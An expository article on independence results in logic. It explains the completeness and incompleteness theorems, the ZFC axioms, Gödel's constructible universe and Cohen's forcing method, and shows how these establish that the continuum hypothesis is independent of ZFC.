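# Independence results, the continuum hypothesis, and how logic and axioms decide what a formal system can settle

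## What it means for a formal system to settle a question

In mathematical logic, a statement is independent of a theory when the theory's axioms neither prove nor refute it. The best-known example is the continuum hypothesis (CH), which Georg Cantor put forward in 1878. It is the conjecture that every infinite set of real numbers is the same size as either the set of whole numbers 0, 1, 2, … or the whole real line. Cantor and David Hilbert both tried to prove it and failed. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Continuum Hypothesis* recounts how results by Kurt Gödel (1938) and Paul Cohen (1963) explain these failures. Together, the results show that the usual axioms of set theory, if consistent, can neither prove nor refute CH.

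A claim of independence has to specify a theory, because every statement follows from some theory, if only one that has it as an axiom. It also has to specify the logic, because the same axioms can have different consequences under different rules of proof.

### Languages, proofs and theories

A formal language consists of strings of symbols from a fixed alphabet, with exact rules for which strings are well formed. All first-order languages share some symbols: variables, the equals sign, the connectives ¬ (not), ∧ (and), ∨ (or) and → (if … then), and the quantifiers ∀ (for all) and ∃ (there is). The other symbols depend on the subject. A language for algebra may add a dot for multiplication, while the language of set theory adds only ∈, for "is a member of". These languages are first-order because their quantifiers range over individual objects but not also over all collections of those objects.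 A sentence is a formula whose variables all fall under quantifiers. "There is an even x" is a sentence, but "x is even" is not, because its truth depends on what x is.

A deductive system is a list of rules for deriving sentences from other sentences. One rule derives ψ from θ and θ → ψ. Another derives ¬θ when assuming θ leads to a contradiction. A proof is a finite sequence of such steps, and a machine can check each one without using the meanings of the symbols. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Classical Logic* (2000) sets out one such system in full.

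A theory is a set of axioms in a stated language, together with everything that follows from them by the rules of a stated logic. It is consistent if there is no sentence θ for which it proves both θ and ¬θ. In classical logic, every sentence follows from θ and ¬θ together, so an inconsistent theory proves every sentence of its language. A consistent theory settles a sentence when it proves the sentence or its negation, and it is complete when it settles every sentence of its language. The sentences it does not settle are independent of it. Logicians also call these sentences undecidable, but they use the same word for a theory when no algorithm can determine which sentences it proves.

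### Models and the completeness theorem

Failing to find a proof does not show that none exists, since proofs can be of any length. Logicians therefore study structures in which the axioms hold instead of searching through proofs.

An interpretation of a language consists of a non-empty collection of objects, called the domain, and a meaning over that domain for each symbol specific to the language. Truth is defined first for short formulas, then for the longer ones built from them. For example, ¬θ is true exactly when θ is not, and ∀x θ is true exactly when θ holds of every object in the domain. A model of a theory is an interpretation in which all its axioms are true. The rules of first-order logic are sound, meaning they never lead from truths to a falsehood, so whatever a theory proves is true in all its models.

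The converse is much less obvious, because a short list of rules might not suffice to derive everything that holds in all models. Gödel proved that it does in his 1929 dissertation. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Kurt Gödel*, the dissertation's main result was the completeness theorem, which states that every consistent set of first-order sentences has a model. Equivalently, if a sentence is true in every model of a first-order theory, the theory proves it.

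The usual proof, which follows Leon Henkin, builds the model from the language itself. It starts with a consistent set of sentences and adds infinitely many new names to the language. For each formula θ(x), it adds the sentence "if anything satisfies θ, then c does", where c is a new name not used before. It then goes through a list of all the sentences in the enlarged language, adding each one that keeps the set consistent. The final set contains, for every sentence, either that sentence or its negation. The names serve as the objects of the model, with two names counted as one object when the set contains an equation between them. A basic sentence is defined to be true exactly when it belongs to the set. The same then holds for longer sentences, so the original axioms are all true in the model.

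The completeness theorem connects independence with models. If a theory T does not prove φ, then T together with ¬φ is consistent, because a contradiction would mean that T proves ¬¬φ and hence φ. By the completeness theorem, T therefore has a model in which φ is false. Similarly, if T does not refute φ, it has a model in which φ is true. The converse follows from soundness, since a model of T in which φ is false rules out any proof of φ from T, and likewise for refutations. So φ is independent of T exactly when φ is true in one model of T and false in another, and building two such models is enough to show that T has no proof or refutation of φ.

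### A small example: groups

Group theory has an example that one can check by hand. A group is a collection of objects with a multiplication that obeys three axioms:

- (x·y)·z = x·(y·z) for all x, y and z.
- There is an element e such that x·e = e·x = x for every x.
- For every x there is a y such that x·y = y·x = e.

The question is whether these axioms settle the sentence "for all x and y, x·y = y·x", that is, whether multiplication commutes.

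The first model is the cyclic group of six elements. It consists of the numbers 0 to 5, with x·y defined as the remainder when x + y is divided by 6, so 4·5 = 3. The first axiom holds because ordinary addition obeys it, 0 serves as e, and each number has a partner that brings the total to 0 or 6 (2 goes with 4, 3 with itself). Multiplication commutes because x + y = y + x.

For the second model, take the six ways of rearranging three cards in a row, and let x·y mean "carry out x, then y". The first axiom holds because both sides mean carrying out x, y and z in that order. Leaving the cards alone serves as e, and each rearrangement can be undone by one of the six. Let s swap the first two cards and t swap the last two. Starting from ABC, s gives BAC and then t gives BCA. In the opposite order, t gives ACB and then s gives CAB. So s·t and t·s are different, and multiplication does not commute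 in this model.

All three group axioms are true in both structures, but the sentence is true in one and false in the other, so no proof from the axioms can establish or refute it. Both groups have six elements, so the difference is not due to size.

A further axiom can settle whether multiplication commutes without mentioning commuting. All groups with five elements are isomorphic, and their multiplication commutes. If we add "there are exactly five elements" to the group axioms, every sentence of the language has the same truth value in all the remaining models, so the enlarged theory is complete by the completeness theorem.

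The group axioms describe many structures, and multiplication commutes in some of them but not all, so nobody regards the independence of commutativity as a gap in mathematics. Set theorists, however, often take their axioms to be an incomplete description of one intended universe of sets. On that view, the independence of CH leaves a real question unanswered, but other mathematicians and philosophers dispute this conclusion.

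### The rules and the axioms

First-order logic is a set of rules for reasoning about any subject. Zermelo-Fraenkel set theory (ZF) is a theory that applies those rules to sets, just as group theory applies them to groups. The two are therefore not competing systems, although people sometimes ask what "first-order logic or ZF" can settle as though they were. Specifying a formal system means choosing both a logic and a set of axioms.

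The rules alone prove exactly the sentences that are true in every interpretation. They prove that something exists, because domains are never empty, but they do not prove that two things exist, because a domain may have a single member. They also prove the law of excluded middle, A ∨ ¬A. The proof assumes ¬(A ∨ ¬A). If A held, then A ∨ ¬A would hold, contradicting the assumption, so ¬A. But A ∨ ¬A also follows from ¬A, which is another contradiction. Hence ¬¬(A ∨ ¬A), and a last rule removes the double negation. Intuitionistic logic, whose supporters do not accept that every meaningful sentence is either true or not true, lacks that rule and does not prove excluded middle.

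Every classical theory in the language of set theory proves "CH or not CH", even one with no axioms, because excluded middle is part of the logic. But a theory can prove this without proving either CH or its negation. Exactly one of the two is true in each model of the theory, but CH may be true in some models and false in others.

Everything specific to sets comes from the axioms, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Set Theory* lists informally. Sets with the same elements are equal. There is an empty set and an infinite set. Any two sets form a pair, and the elements of a set's elements form its union. The subsets of any set form its power set. For any set A and any property that a formula can express, the Separation axioms provide the set of elements of A with that property. The restriction to elements of A blocks Russell's paradox, in which the set of all sets that are not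 members of themselves would be a member of itself exactly when it is not. Replacement collects the values of a definable function on a set into a set, and Foundation requires every non-empty set to have an element that shares no element with it. These axioms make up ZF. ZFC adds the axiom of choice: for any set of non-empty sets that do not overlap, some set contains exactly one element from each.

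Separation and Replacement are each an infinite list of axioms, one for each suitable formula, but an algorithm can still check whether any given sentence is an axiom. The theory is strong enough to serve as a standard foundation for mathematics, with numbers, functions and groups all defined as sets.

### Sizes of infinity and the continuum hypothesis

Cantor compared infinite sets by pairing off their elements. Two sets have the same size, or cardinality, when there is a one-to-one correspondence (a bijection) between them. There are as many even numbers as whole numbers, because pairing each whole number n with 2n leaves no number in either set unpaired. A set is countable if it is finite or has the same size as the set of whole numbers.

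In a letter in late 1873, Cantor asked Richard Dedekind whether the real numbers are countable. Dedekind replied with a proof that the algebraic numbers, the solutions of polynomial equations with whole-number coefficients, are countable. A few days later Cantor proved that the real numbers are not. He published both results in 1874, and his use of Dedekind's ideas damaged their relationship, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Early Development of Set Theory* (2007).

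Cantor's better-known proof, the diagonal argument, dates from 1892. Given any list S₀, S₁, S₂, … of sets of whole numbers, let D be the set that contains each number n exactly when Sₙ does not. D differs from S₀ on whether it contains 0, from S₁ on whether it contains 1, and so on, so D is not on the list. Therefore no list contains every set of whole numbers. There are exactly as many real numbers as sets of whole numbers, because an infinite string of zeros and ones can describe a set of whole numbers and can also be read as a binary fraction. (Some fractions have two such strings, but this does not affect the size.) So no list contains every real number either. The same argument shows that every set is smaller than its power set, so there is no largest size.

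Cantor introduced the transfinite ordinals in 1883 to put the sizes in order. They continue the count after all the finite numbers with ω, ω + 1, ω + 2 and so on. He proved that the set of all ordinals with only countably many predecessors is uncountable, and that no size lies between its size and that of the whole numbers. In the notation he adopted in 1895, the whole numbers have size aleph-0 and this set has size aleph-1. The sizes after that are aleph-2, aleph-3 and further alephs.

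The diagonal argument shows that the real line, or continuum, is larger than aleph-0, but not by how much. The continuum has the same size as the collection of all sets of whole numbers, which is 2^(aleph-0) because each whole number is either in or out of a given set. CH in its sharper form is the equation 2^(aleph-0) = aleph-1. In ZFC this is equivalent to the 1878 conjecture that no set of real numbers has a size strictly between aleph-0 and the size of the continuum. Without the axiom of choice, the equation is the stronger claim because it implies that the real numbers can be well-ordered, meaning arranged so that every non-empty subset has a first element.

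Cantor proved a special case of the continuum hypothesis. He showed that a closed set of real numbers, one that contains all its limit points, is either countable or as large as the continuum. In 1916 Pavel Aleksandrov and Felix Hausdorff extended this to the Borel sets, a much wider class. A set of intermediate size, if there is one, must therefore be more complicated than any Borel set.

Hilbert (1900), in *Mathematical Problems*, placed CH first on his list of problems for the new century and called it "very plausible". He also said he was convinced that every definite mathematical problem can be settled exactly, and that in mathematics there is no *ignorabimus* ("we shall not know"). He counted a problem as settled if it was answered or if someone proved that no solution was possible on the given hypotheses, as had happened with squaring the circle and with attempts to prove Euclid's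 axiom of parallels. An independence proof for CH is a settlement of the second kind. But Hilbert also described the continuum as a system of things about which the true propositions are exactly those that follow from the axioms in finitely many steps. By that standard, if the axioms leave CH open, neither CH nor its negation is true. The standard fits the ordinary idea of truth only if the axioms settle every question.

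### The incompleteness theorems

In 1931 Gödel showed that for most of mathematics no such axioms exist. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Gödel’s Incompleteness Theorems* gives the exact hypotheses. Let F be a theory such that

- an algorithm can tell whether any given sentence is an axiom of F;
- F is consistent;
- F contains Robinson arithmetic, or can translate it into its own language.

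Robinson arithmetic has seven axioms about zero, the next number, addition and multiplication, and it does not include mathematical induction. If a formal system F is consistent, can prove these seven axioms, and has axioms that an algorithm can list, then some sentence in the language of F can be neither proved nor refuted in F. This is the first incompleteness theorem in the form that J. Barkley Rosser gave it in 1936.

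Gödel's proof encodes formulas and proofs as whole numbers. "The number p encodes a proof in F of the sentence with code s" is then an arithmetical relation, and F can verify or refute each particular instance of it. Gödel constructed a sentence G for which F proves that G holds if and only if no number encodes a proof of G. If F proved G, some number would encode that proof. F would verify this and so also prove ¬G, which would make F inconsistent. If F is consistent but proved ¬G, it would prove that some number encodes a proof of G, while refuting this for each individual number. Consistency alone does not rule this out, so Gödel made a stronger assumption. Rosser later removed the need for it by using a different sentence.

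The second theorem requires F to contain slightly more arithmetic. It states that if F is consistent, F does not prove Con(F), the arithmetical sentence that expresses F's consistency. The first half of the argument above can be formalized in F, so F proves Con(F) → G, and a proof of Con(F) would yield a proof of G. The theorem applies to ZFC, which is why independence results about ZFC carry the condition "if ZFC is consistent". An inconsistent ZFC would prove both CH and its negation, and a consistent ZFC cannot prove its own consistency.

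Each hypothesis is necessary. In 1929 Mojżesz Presburger proved that the theory of whole numbers with addition but no multiplication is complete. Alfred Tarski proved the same for Euclidean geometry and for the first-order theory of the real numbers with both operations. The theory of the real numbers can be complete because its language cannot define the set of whole numbers. The set of all true sentences of arithmetic is also consistent and complete, but no algorithm can recognise its members, so it is of no use as a list of axioms. When F satisfies the hypotheses, adding a sentence that F neither proves nor refutes gives a new theory that also satisfies them and leaves some other sentence unsettled, so adding such axioms one at a time never produces a complete theory. In group theory, by contrast, one extra axiom about the number of elements was enough for completeness.

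Gödel's completeness and incompleteness theorems do not conflict, despite their names. The completeness theorem concerns the rules of first-order logic, which suffice to derive whatever is true in all models of the axioms. The incompleteness theorems concern axioms that allow models in which different statements are true.

Wolchover (2026), in *What Do Gödel’s Incompleteness Theorems Truly Mean?*, gives the popular version, that no formal system of mathematics can be complete and some true statements will never follow from its axioms. Tarski's theories are complete, so the first claim has exceptions. In the second claim, "true" means true of the ordinary whole numbers. If F is a consistent theory of arithmetic, G is true in that sense, because no number encodes a proof of it. Yet by the completeness theorem F also has a model in which G is false. That model contains an element that satisfies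 the formula for "encodes a proof of G". Since F refutes this formula for each of 0, 1, 2, …, the element must come after all the ordinary numbers. Logicians call such models non-standard. G is unprovable in F, but a stronger theory may prove it.

None of this shows that CH is independent of ZFC. The first incompleteness theorem provides a sentence constructed to be undecidable, but it does not establish whether ZFC settles a question that mathematicians had asked for other reasons. Proving that CH is independent required finding two models of ZFC, one in which CH holds and one in which it fails.

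### Countable models and Skolem's paradox

If first-order set theory has a model, it has a countable one. Leopold Löwenheim proved in 1915 that any first-order sentence with a model has a countable model, and Thoralf Skolem extended the result to sets of sentences in 1922. In its usual form, the Löwenheim-Skolem theorem states that if an infinite structure satisfies a countable set of first-order sentences, then so does a countably infinite one. Henkin's construction explains this because it builds the model from names, and a countable language needs only countably many. By the upward version of the theorem, the same sentences also have models of every larger infinite size. First-order axioms with an infinite model therefore never determine how large their models are. Axioms in full second-order logic can, but that logic has no complete proof procedure.

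The axioms of ZFC form a countable collection of first-order sentences, so by the Löwenheim–Skolem theorem, if they have a model, they have a countable model M. But ZFC proves that uncountable sets exist, so M contains an object m that satisfies the formula for "x is uncountable". Since M has only countably many objects, m has at most countably many members in M. So m seems to be both countable and uncountable. This is Skolem's paradox, and no choice of axioms avoids it, because the theorem applies to every first-order axiomatisation of set theory.

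Skolem explained in 1922 why there is no contradiction, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Skolem's Paradox* works through the explanation in detail. "x is uncountable" means that there is no function f that is a bijection between the whole numbers and x. When this formula is evaluated in M, "there is no f" ranges only over the objects in M. The formula is true of m because the bijections that exist between the whole numbers and m all lie outside M. The paradox comes from reading one formula in two ways, first with its quantifiers restricted to M and then with them ranging over all sets.

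This is easiest to see in transitive models, where membership is real membership and every element of a set in the model is also in the model. If such a model contains both a function and a set, the function satisfies the definition of a bijection from the whole numbers to the set in the model exactly when it really is one. A countable set can therefore be uncountable in the model only because the model lacks the functions that would count it. The diagonal argument still works inside the model, so whenever the model contains a list of sets of whole numbers, it also contains a set of whole numbers that is not on the list. Outside the model, there is a list of all the sets of whole numbers in the model, but the model does not contain that list.

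CH is likewise a statement about which sets and bijections exist. In a countable model, every infinite set is countable when seen from outside, so whether CH holds there depends on which sets of real numbers the model contains and which bijections it contains between them, rather than on how large the sets really are. CH can therefore hold in one model of ZFC and fail in another because one of them contains functions or sets of real numbers that the other lacks.

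## Proving that the standard axioms leave the continuum hypothesis open

Gödel and Cohen each started from one universe of sets and obtained another. Gödel kept only the sets that can be defined step by step and showed that they form a universe in which CH is true. Cohen invented forcing, a method of enlarging a model of set theory with a new set to change which statements are true in it, and used it to obtain models in which CH is false.

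In the arguments below, as often in set theory, "real number" means a set of whole numbers.

### The constructible universe

Gödel's universe, called L, grows in stages, one for each ordinal. The stage L₀ is empty. The stage after L_α consists of every subset of L_α that some first-order formula defines over L_α. The formula's quantifiers range over L_α only, and it may refer to finitely many particular elements of L_α. At a limit ordinal such as ω, which has no immediate predecessor, the stage is the union of all earlier stages. A set is constructible if it belongs to some stage, and L is the collection of all constructible sets.

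The finite stages leave nothing out, because a formula can define any finite set by listing its elements. The first omissions come at L_(ω+1), which contains only countably many of the uncountably many subsets of L_ω, because there are only countably many formulas and countably many finite lists of elements for them to refer to. These subsets include the set of primes and every other set of whole numbers that a formula of arithmetic defines. The set of codes of true arithmetical sentences first appears in L_(ω+2), and more real numbers appear at later stages.

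L is too large to be a set, so "φ is true in L" is shorthand for a translation of φ in which "for all x" becomes "for all constructible x" and "there is an x" becomes "there is a constructible x". ZF proves the translation of each of its own axioms:

- Extensionality and Foundation hold because every element of a constructible set is constructible and membership keeps its usual meaning.
- Pairs, unions and an infinite set each have a simple definition over some stage.
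- Separation requires the set of those x in a for which φ is true in L. The quantifiers of φ range over all of L, while definitions at a stage range over that stage only. But there is always a stage L_β, containing a, in which φ has the same truth value as in L for all elements of L_β. To find it, start with a stage containing a, go on to a later stage that contains an example for every true "there is" claim about its elements that occurs inside φ, repeat this infinitely often, and take the union. The required set is definable over L_β and so appears at the next stage.
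- For Power Set, note that each constructible subset of a appears at some stage. By Replacement in the surrounding universe, some stage comes after all of these, and a formula over that stage defines the set of all constructible subsets of a. Replacement in L follows in a similar way.

The axiom of choice also holds in L, even if it fails in the full universe of sets. One can well-order all of L by putting sets from earlier stages first and ordering the sets within a stage by the formulas and elements that define them. Choosing the least element of each nonempty set then gives a choice function.

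### Counting the real numbers in L

Aaronson (2020) explains in *The Complete Idiot's Guide to the Independence of the Continuum Hypothesis* that Gödel counted the real numbers in L and found exactly aleph-1, rather than checking each infinite set of them for an intermediate size.

We count the real numbers inside L. The statement that every set is constructible, written V = L, is true there and is also a candidate for a new axiom. Let ω₁ be the first ordinal with uncountably many predecessors. The main step is to show that every real number, coded as a set of whole numbers, appears at a stage before ω₁, although the construction does not obviously prevent such a set from first appearing much later.

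Suppose x belongs to some enormous stage L_β, where β is a limit ordinal. By the Löwenheim-Skolem theorem, L_β has a countable part N that contains x and all the whole numbers, and in which every formula has the same truth value as in L_β. N may have gaps, because it can contain an uncountable set but only countably many of that set's elements. To close the gaps, we work upwards from the empty set, removing from each set in N any elements that are not in N and replacing the remaining elements with their new versions. The result is a countable transitive set with the same pattern of membership as N. The whole numbers and x do not change, because all their elements were already in N.

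Every set in L_β belongs to some earlier stage. The sentence expressing this is therefore also true in the countable transitive set, and Gödel proved that such a transitive set must be a stage L_γ. Since L_γ is countable and contains every ordinal below γ, γ is less than ω₁. So x appears at a countable stage, however large β is.

Each stage of L before ω₁ is countable, because a countable stage allows only countably many definitions. There are aleph-1 such stages, so together they contain at most aleph-1 real numbers. By Cantor's theorem there are at least aleph-1, so CH is true in L. The same argument at higher stages proves that L also satisfies the generalized continuum hypothesis (GCH), which states that 2^(aleph-α) = aleph-(α+1) for every ordinal α.

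If ZF is consistent, ZFC cannot refute CH. Suppose someone derived a contradiction from ZFC and CH. Restricting every quantifier in the derivation to constructible sets would turn each axiom into a theorem of ZF, so the derivation would end in a contradiction in ZF.

### Adding real numbers to a model

Assuming only ZFC, discarding sets from the universe cannot also give a model where CH fails. Any transitive model of ZF that contains all the ordinals contains all of L. ZFC cannot refute V = L, and if V = L holds, the only such model is the whole universe, where CH is true.

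Cohen worked in the other direction, toward a model in which CH is false. The construction starts with a countable transitive model M of ZFC. Let κ be the ordinal that plays the role of aleph-2 in M. Seen from outside M, κ is countable, so one can choose a different real number for each ordinal below κ. If M contained a list of these numbers, it would have at least aleph-2 real numbers and CH would be false in M. If it does not, one can try to add the list. *A beginner's guide to forcing* (Chow, 2007) compares this to adjoining a new element to a ring, where everything the new element generates must also be added.

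The list of new real numbers cannot be arbitrary. Since M is countable, some real number encodes an ordering of the whole numbers with the same pattern as all the ordinals in M. ZFC proves that every well-ordering matches some ordinal, so a transitive model of ZFC containing this real number would also contain an ordinal larger than any in M. An enlargement of M with the same ordinals therefore cannot include it, so the new real numbers must carry no information about M that is visible only from outside M. Cohen called sets that meet this requirement "generic".

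### Conditions and dense sets

Cohen described the new real numbers through finite pieces of information, called conditions. A condition is a finite partial function from κ × {0, 1, 2, …} to {0, 1}. If it sends (α, n) to 1, the new real number r_α will contain n, and if it sends (α, n) to 0, r_α will not. Here are three conditions:

- p = {(0, 0) ↦ 1, (0, 1) ↦ 0, (7, 0) ↦ 1}
- q = {(0, 0) ↦ 1, (0, 1) ↦ 0, (7, 0) ↦ 1, (0, 2) ↦ 0, (7, 2) ↦ 1}
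- s = {(0, 0) ↦ 0}

Under p, r₀ contains 0 but not 1, and r₇ contains 0, so r₀ and r₇ could still be equal. The condition q extends p with two entries that put 2 in r₇ but not in r₀, which makes r₀ and r₇ different. The conditions p and s are incompatible, meaning that no condition extends both, because p puts 0 in r₀ and s excludes it.

A set of conditions is dense if every condition has an extension in it. For any two ordinals α and β below κ, the conditions that make r_α and r_β different form a dense set. Because conditions are finite, any given condition has no entry at (α, n) or (β, n) for some number n. Adding (α, n) ↦ 0 and (β, n) ↦ 1 gives an extension that makes r_α and r_β different. The condition q extends p in this way, with n = 2.

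The conditions with an entry at (α, n) are also dense, since one can add that entry to any condition that lacks it. For each real number x in M, the conditions that make r_α differ from x are dense too.

A generic set G is a set of conditions that meets every dense set in M. Any two conditions in G must also have a common extension in G, and G must contain every condition that some member of G extends. Such a G exists because M is countable. We can therefore list the dense sets in M as D₀, D₁, D₂, … and choose a condition in D₀, then an extension of it in D₁, then an extension of that in D₂, and so on. G consists of all conditions that some condition in this sequence extends.

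The conditions in G combine into one function F defined on all of κ × {0, 1, 2, …}. Its rows are the real numbers r_α, which differ from each other and from every real number in M. They are unlike typical results of tossing a coin because, as Moore (2019) notes in *The method of forcing*, the proportion of numbers below n that belong to r_α has no limit as n grows. Any condition has an extension with a very long run of zeros or of ones in row α, so the proportion comes close to 0 and close to 1 infinitely often.

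### How the old model determines truth in the new one

The enlarged model, M[G], is the smallest transitive model of ZFC that contains G and everything in M. It has the same ordinals as M. M does not contain G, but it contains a name for every element of M[G]. A name is a set of pairs, each consisting of another name and a condition. Given G, the value of a name is the set of values of the names it pairs with conditions in G.

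A condition p forces a sentence φ, written p ⊩ φ, if φ is true in M[G] for every generic G that contains p. For instance, q forces "r₀ ≠ r₇". Two facts make this relation useful:

- If φ is true in M[G], some condition in G forces it.
- For each formula φ, there is a formula that defines in M which conditions force φ.

So every truth about M[G] follows from a finite piece of information in G, and what each piece implies can be determined within M, even though M does not contain G. The definition of forcing inside M starts with short formulas and builds up to longer ones. For example, p forces ¬φ exactly when no extension of p forces φ.

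These facts are also why M[G] satisfies ZFC. For Separation, suppose a set a in M[G] has the name τ. The pairs (σ, p) in which σ occurs in τ and p forces "σ is in τ and φ(σ)" form a name for the set of elements of a that satisfy φ. By the second fact, Separation in M provides this name. For Power Set, a similar construction gives every subset of a in M[G] a name built from the names in τ and the conditions. Power Set in M collects all names of this form into one set, which serves as a name for a set containing every subset of a.

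### When cardinals collapse

M[G] contains κ different real numbers, and κ was aleph-2 in M. This does not yet prove that CH is false in M[G], because κ may not be aleph-2 there. Being aleph-2 depends on which bijections exist, and M[G] may contain bijections that M lacks. If forcing had made M's aleph-1 countable and left κ uncountable, κ would be the aleph-1 of M[G]. We would then know only that M[G] has at least aleph-1 real numbers, which is true of every model of ZFC.

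Some forcings do collapse cardinals in this way. Moore's example uses finite sequences of real numbers in M as its conditions, with longer sequences extending shorter ones. For each real number x in M, the sequences that contain x are dense, since one can add x to the end of any sequence. The generic sequence therefore lists all the real numbers in M, so M's continuum becomes countable in M[G]. M[G] still has uncountably many real numbers, because Cantor's theorem holds there.

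Cohen's conditions avoid this because they satisfy the countable chain condition, meaning that every family of pairwise incompatible conditions is countable. If a fair coin is tossed for each pair (α, n), a condition with k entries corresponds to the event that k particular tosses come out as specified, which has probability 1/2^k. Incompatible conditions correspond to events that cannot both occur. A pairwise incompatible family can therefore contain at most 2^k conditions with k entries, or their probabilities would add up to more than 1. Since the family has finitely many conditions for each k, it is countable. Moore proves the same result in terms of measurable sets.

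The countable chain condition keeps cardinals from collapsing. Suppose some condition p forces a function f to map M's aleph-1 onto κ. For each α below M's aleph-1, let F(α) be the set of ordinals β such that some extension of p forces f(α) = β. M contains F, because forcing is definable there. Conditions that force different values of f(α) are incompatible, since a common extension would force f(α) to have two values. So each F(α) is countable in M by the countable chain condition, and the union of these sets has at most aleph-1 elements in M. The union contains every value of f, so f cannot map onto κ. The same argument shows that no function in M[G] maps the whole numbers onto M's aleph-1.

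The same ordinals are therefore aleph-1 and aleph-2 in both M and M[G], so M[G] has at least aleph-2 real numbers and CH is false in it. If CH was true in M, M[G] has exactly aleph-2 real numbers, and the aleph-1 real numbers of M form a set of intermediate size in M[G]. Cohen's proof produces this intermediate set by adding real numbers to enlarge the continuum, whereas Aaronson had expected it to insert a strange set between the whole numbers and the existing continuum.

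The preservation argument also uses the axiom of choice in M, for instance to conclude that a countable union of countable sets is countable. *Forcing over choiceless models and generic absoluteness* (2022) notes that without choice, even a forcing with the countable chain condition can collapse aleph-1.

### Switching CH on and off

A different set of conditions makes CH true. These conditions are the countable partial functions from ω₁ to the real numbers, with "countable", "ω₁" and "real numbers" as defined in M. For any real number x in M, the conditions that take x as a value are dense, because a countable condition leaves some ordinal below ω₁ outside its domain. The generic function therefore maps ω₁ onto the real numbers in M.

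The proof also requires that the forcing add no new real numbers and leave ω₁ uncountable. Both hold because every infinite sequence of conditions, each extending the one before, has a common extension, namely its union. If a condition forces f to be a function from the whole numbers to elements of M, we can extend it to fix f(0), extend the result to fix f(1), and so on. The union of these conditions fixes every value of f, so f was already in M. Hence M[G] has no new real numbers and no new function that counts ω₁, and CH is true in it.

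This forcing need not satisfy the countable chain condition. If M has aleph-2 real numbers, the forcing collapses M's aleph-2 to aleph-1, as intended. M and M[G] then have the same real numbers, but M[G] has a function from ω₁ onto them that M lacks, so CH is false in M and true in M[G].

Adding Cohen's real numbers to M[G] makes CH false again, and one can alternate between the two forcings any number of times. Set theorists call a statement with this property a switch. Some changes made by forcing are permanent. Once forcing has made an uncountable set countable, the set stays countable in every further extension, because each extension still contains the function that counts it.

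### Which sizes the continuum can have

Cohen's argument also works for sizes other than aleph-2. For example, adding aleph-17 real numbers to a model of ZFC and CH gives a model in which the continuum has size aleph-17. But ZFC rules out some sizes. Julius König proved that the continuum cannot be the limit of countably many smaller sizes, which excludes aleph-ω, the first size after all of aleph-0, aleph-1, aleph-2 and so on.

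He argues by diagonalization. Suppose there were exactly aleph-ω real numbers. Then they would form the union of sets A₀, A₁, A₂, …, where Aₙ has size aleph-n. A single real number can encode any infinite sequence of real numbers, just as one infinite string of digits can be split into infinitely many strings. For each n, look at the n-th terms of the sequences whose codes belong to Aₙ. There are at most aleph-n of these terms, so some real number yₙ is not among them. The sequence y₀, y₁, y₂, … has a code, which belongs to some Aₙ. So yₙ is the n-th term of a sequence with a code in Aₙ, which contradicts the choice of yₙ.

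An attempt to force the continuum to equal aleph-ω illustrates the theorem. If GCH holds in M and one adds aleph-ω real numbers by Cohen's method, the construction also produces names for further real numbers, and the continuum in the resulting model has size aleph-(ω+1).

William Easton showed in the autumn of 1963 that ZFC proves very little about power sets at the other regular sizes either. An infinite size is regular if it is not the limit of fewer, smaller sizes. Aleph-0, aleph-1 and aleph-17 are regular, but aleph-ω is not. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives Easton's theorem in terms of a function that assigns to each regular size κ an intended value for 2^κ. If ZFC is consistent, so is ZFC together with the claim that all these values are correct, provided the function has a suitable definition and meets three requirements:

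- Larger sizes never receive smaller values.
- The value for κ is greater than κ, as Cantor's theorem requires.
- The value for κ is not a limit of κ or fewer smaller sizes, as König's theorem requires.

ZFC allows 2^(aleph-0) and 2^(aleph-1) to both be aleph-2, or 2^(aleph-0) to be aleph-2 and 2^(aleph-1) to be aleph-17. It proves much more about sizes that are not regular. Saharon Shelah showed that if 2^(aleph-n) is below aleph-ω for every whole number n, then 2^(aleph-ω) is less than aleph-(ω₄), where ω₄ is the first ordinal of size aleph-4. Forcing cannot violate this bound because ZFC proves it.

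### What the independence proof assumes

The forcing argument began with a countable transitive model of ZFC, and assuming that one exists is stronger than assuming that ZFC is consistent. A transitive model has the ordinary whole numbers, so arithmetical statements have their ordinary truth values in it. If such a model exists, ZFC is consistent, so Con(ZFC), the arithmetical statement that ZFC is consistent, is true in the model. ZFC + Con(ZFC) is therefore consistent too. In *The set-theoretic multiverse* (2011), the set theorist Joel David Hamkins points out that one can repeat this step transfinitely many times, so consistency alone does not yield a transitive model.

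The usual remedy relies on the fact that a proof uses only finitely many axioms. For any finite list of axioms of ZFC, ZFC proves that the list has a countable transitive model. Now suppose someone found a proof of CH in ZFC. Batzoglou (2022), in *Independence of the Continuum Hypothesis*, describes how to convert it into a contradiction:

1. List the axioms used in the proof, and add the finitely many others that the forcing argument needs.
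2. Prove in ZFC that this finite list has a countable transitive model M.
3. Force over M to obtain M[G], in which all the axioms used in the proof are true and CH is false.
4. Apply the supposed proof inside M[G]. CH is then both true and false there, so ZFC is inconsistent.

A computer could carry out this conversion, since it only rearranges strings of symbols. Aaronson stresses that elementary arithmetic can prove that the procedure works, even though the strings refer to uncountable sets. In *The formal verification of the ctm approach to forcing*, Gunther, Pagano and colleagues (2022) identified a sufficient list of Replacement axioms. If M satisfies Zermelo's weaker set theory with choice, 21 instances of Replacement are enough to build a model where CH is false, and one more is enough to build one where CH is true. M must also satisfy further instances for any Replacement axioms that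 the new model is to satisfy.

Therefore, if ZF is consistent, ZFC neither proves nor refutes CH. We don't need to assume separately that ZFC is consistent, because Gödel showed that adding the axiom of choice to a consistent ZF never produces a contradiction.

### Machine-checked proofs

Mathematicians have also checked the independence proof by computer, using programs called proof assistants. A person writes the definitions and arguments in a formal language, and a small trusted component of the program verifies every step. *A Formal Proof of the Independence of the Continuum Hypothesis* (Han and van Doorn, 2020) presents the first such proof, written in Lean 3 as part of the Flypitch project. The result was one of six on Freek Wiedijk's list of a hundred theorems to formalize that were not yet formalized in 2019.

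Han and van Doorn used Boolean-valued models instead of a countable transitive model and a generic set. In a Boolean-valued model, a sentence can have many values between "true" and "false". Roughly, the value of a sentence indicates which generic sets would make it true. Any conclusion proved from fully true premises is also fully true, so a model in which the axioms of ZFC are fully true and CH is fully false shows that ZFC does not prove CH.

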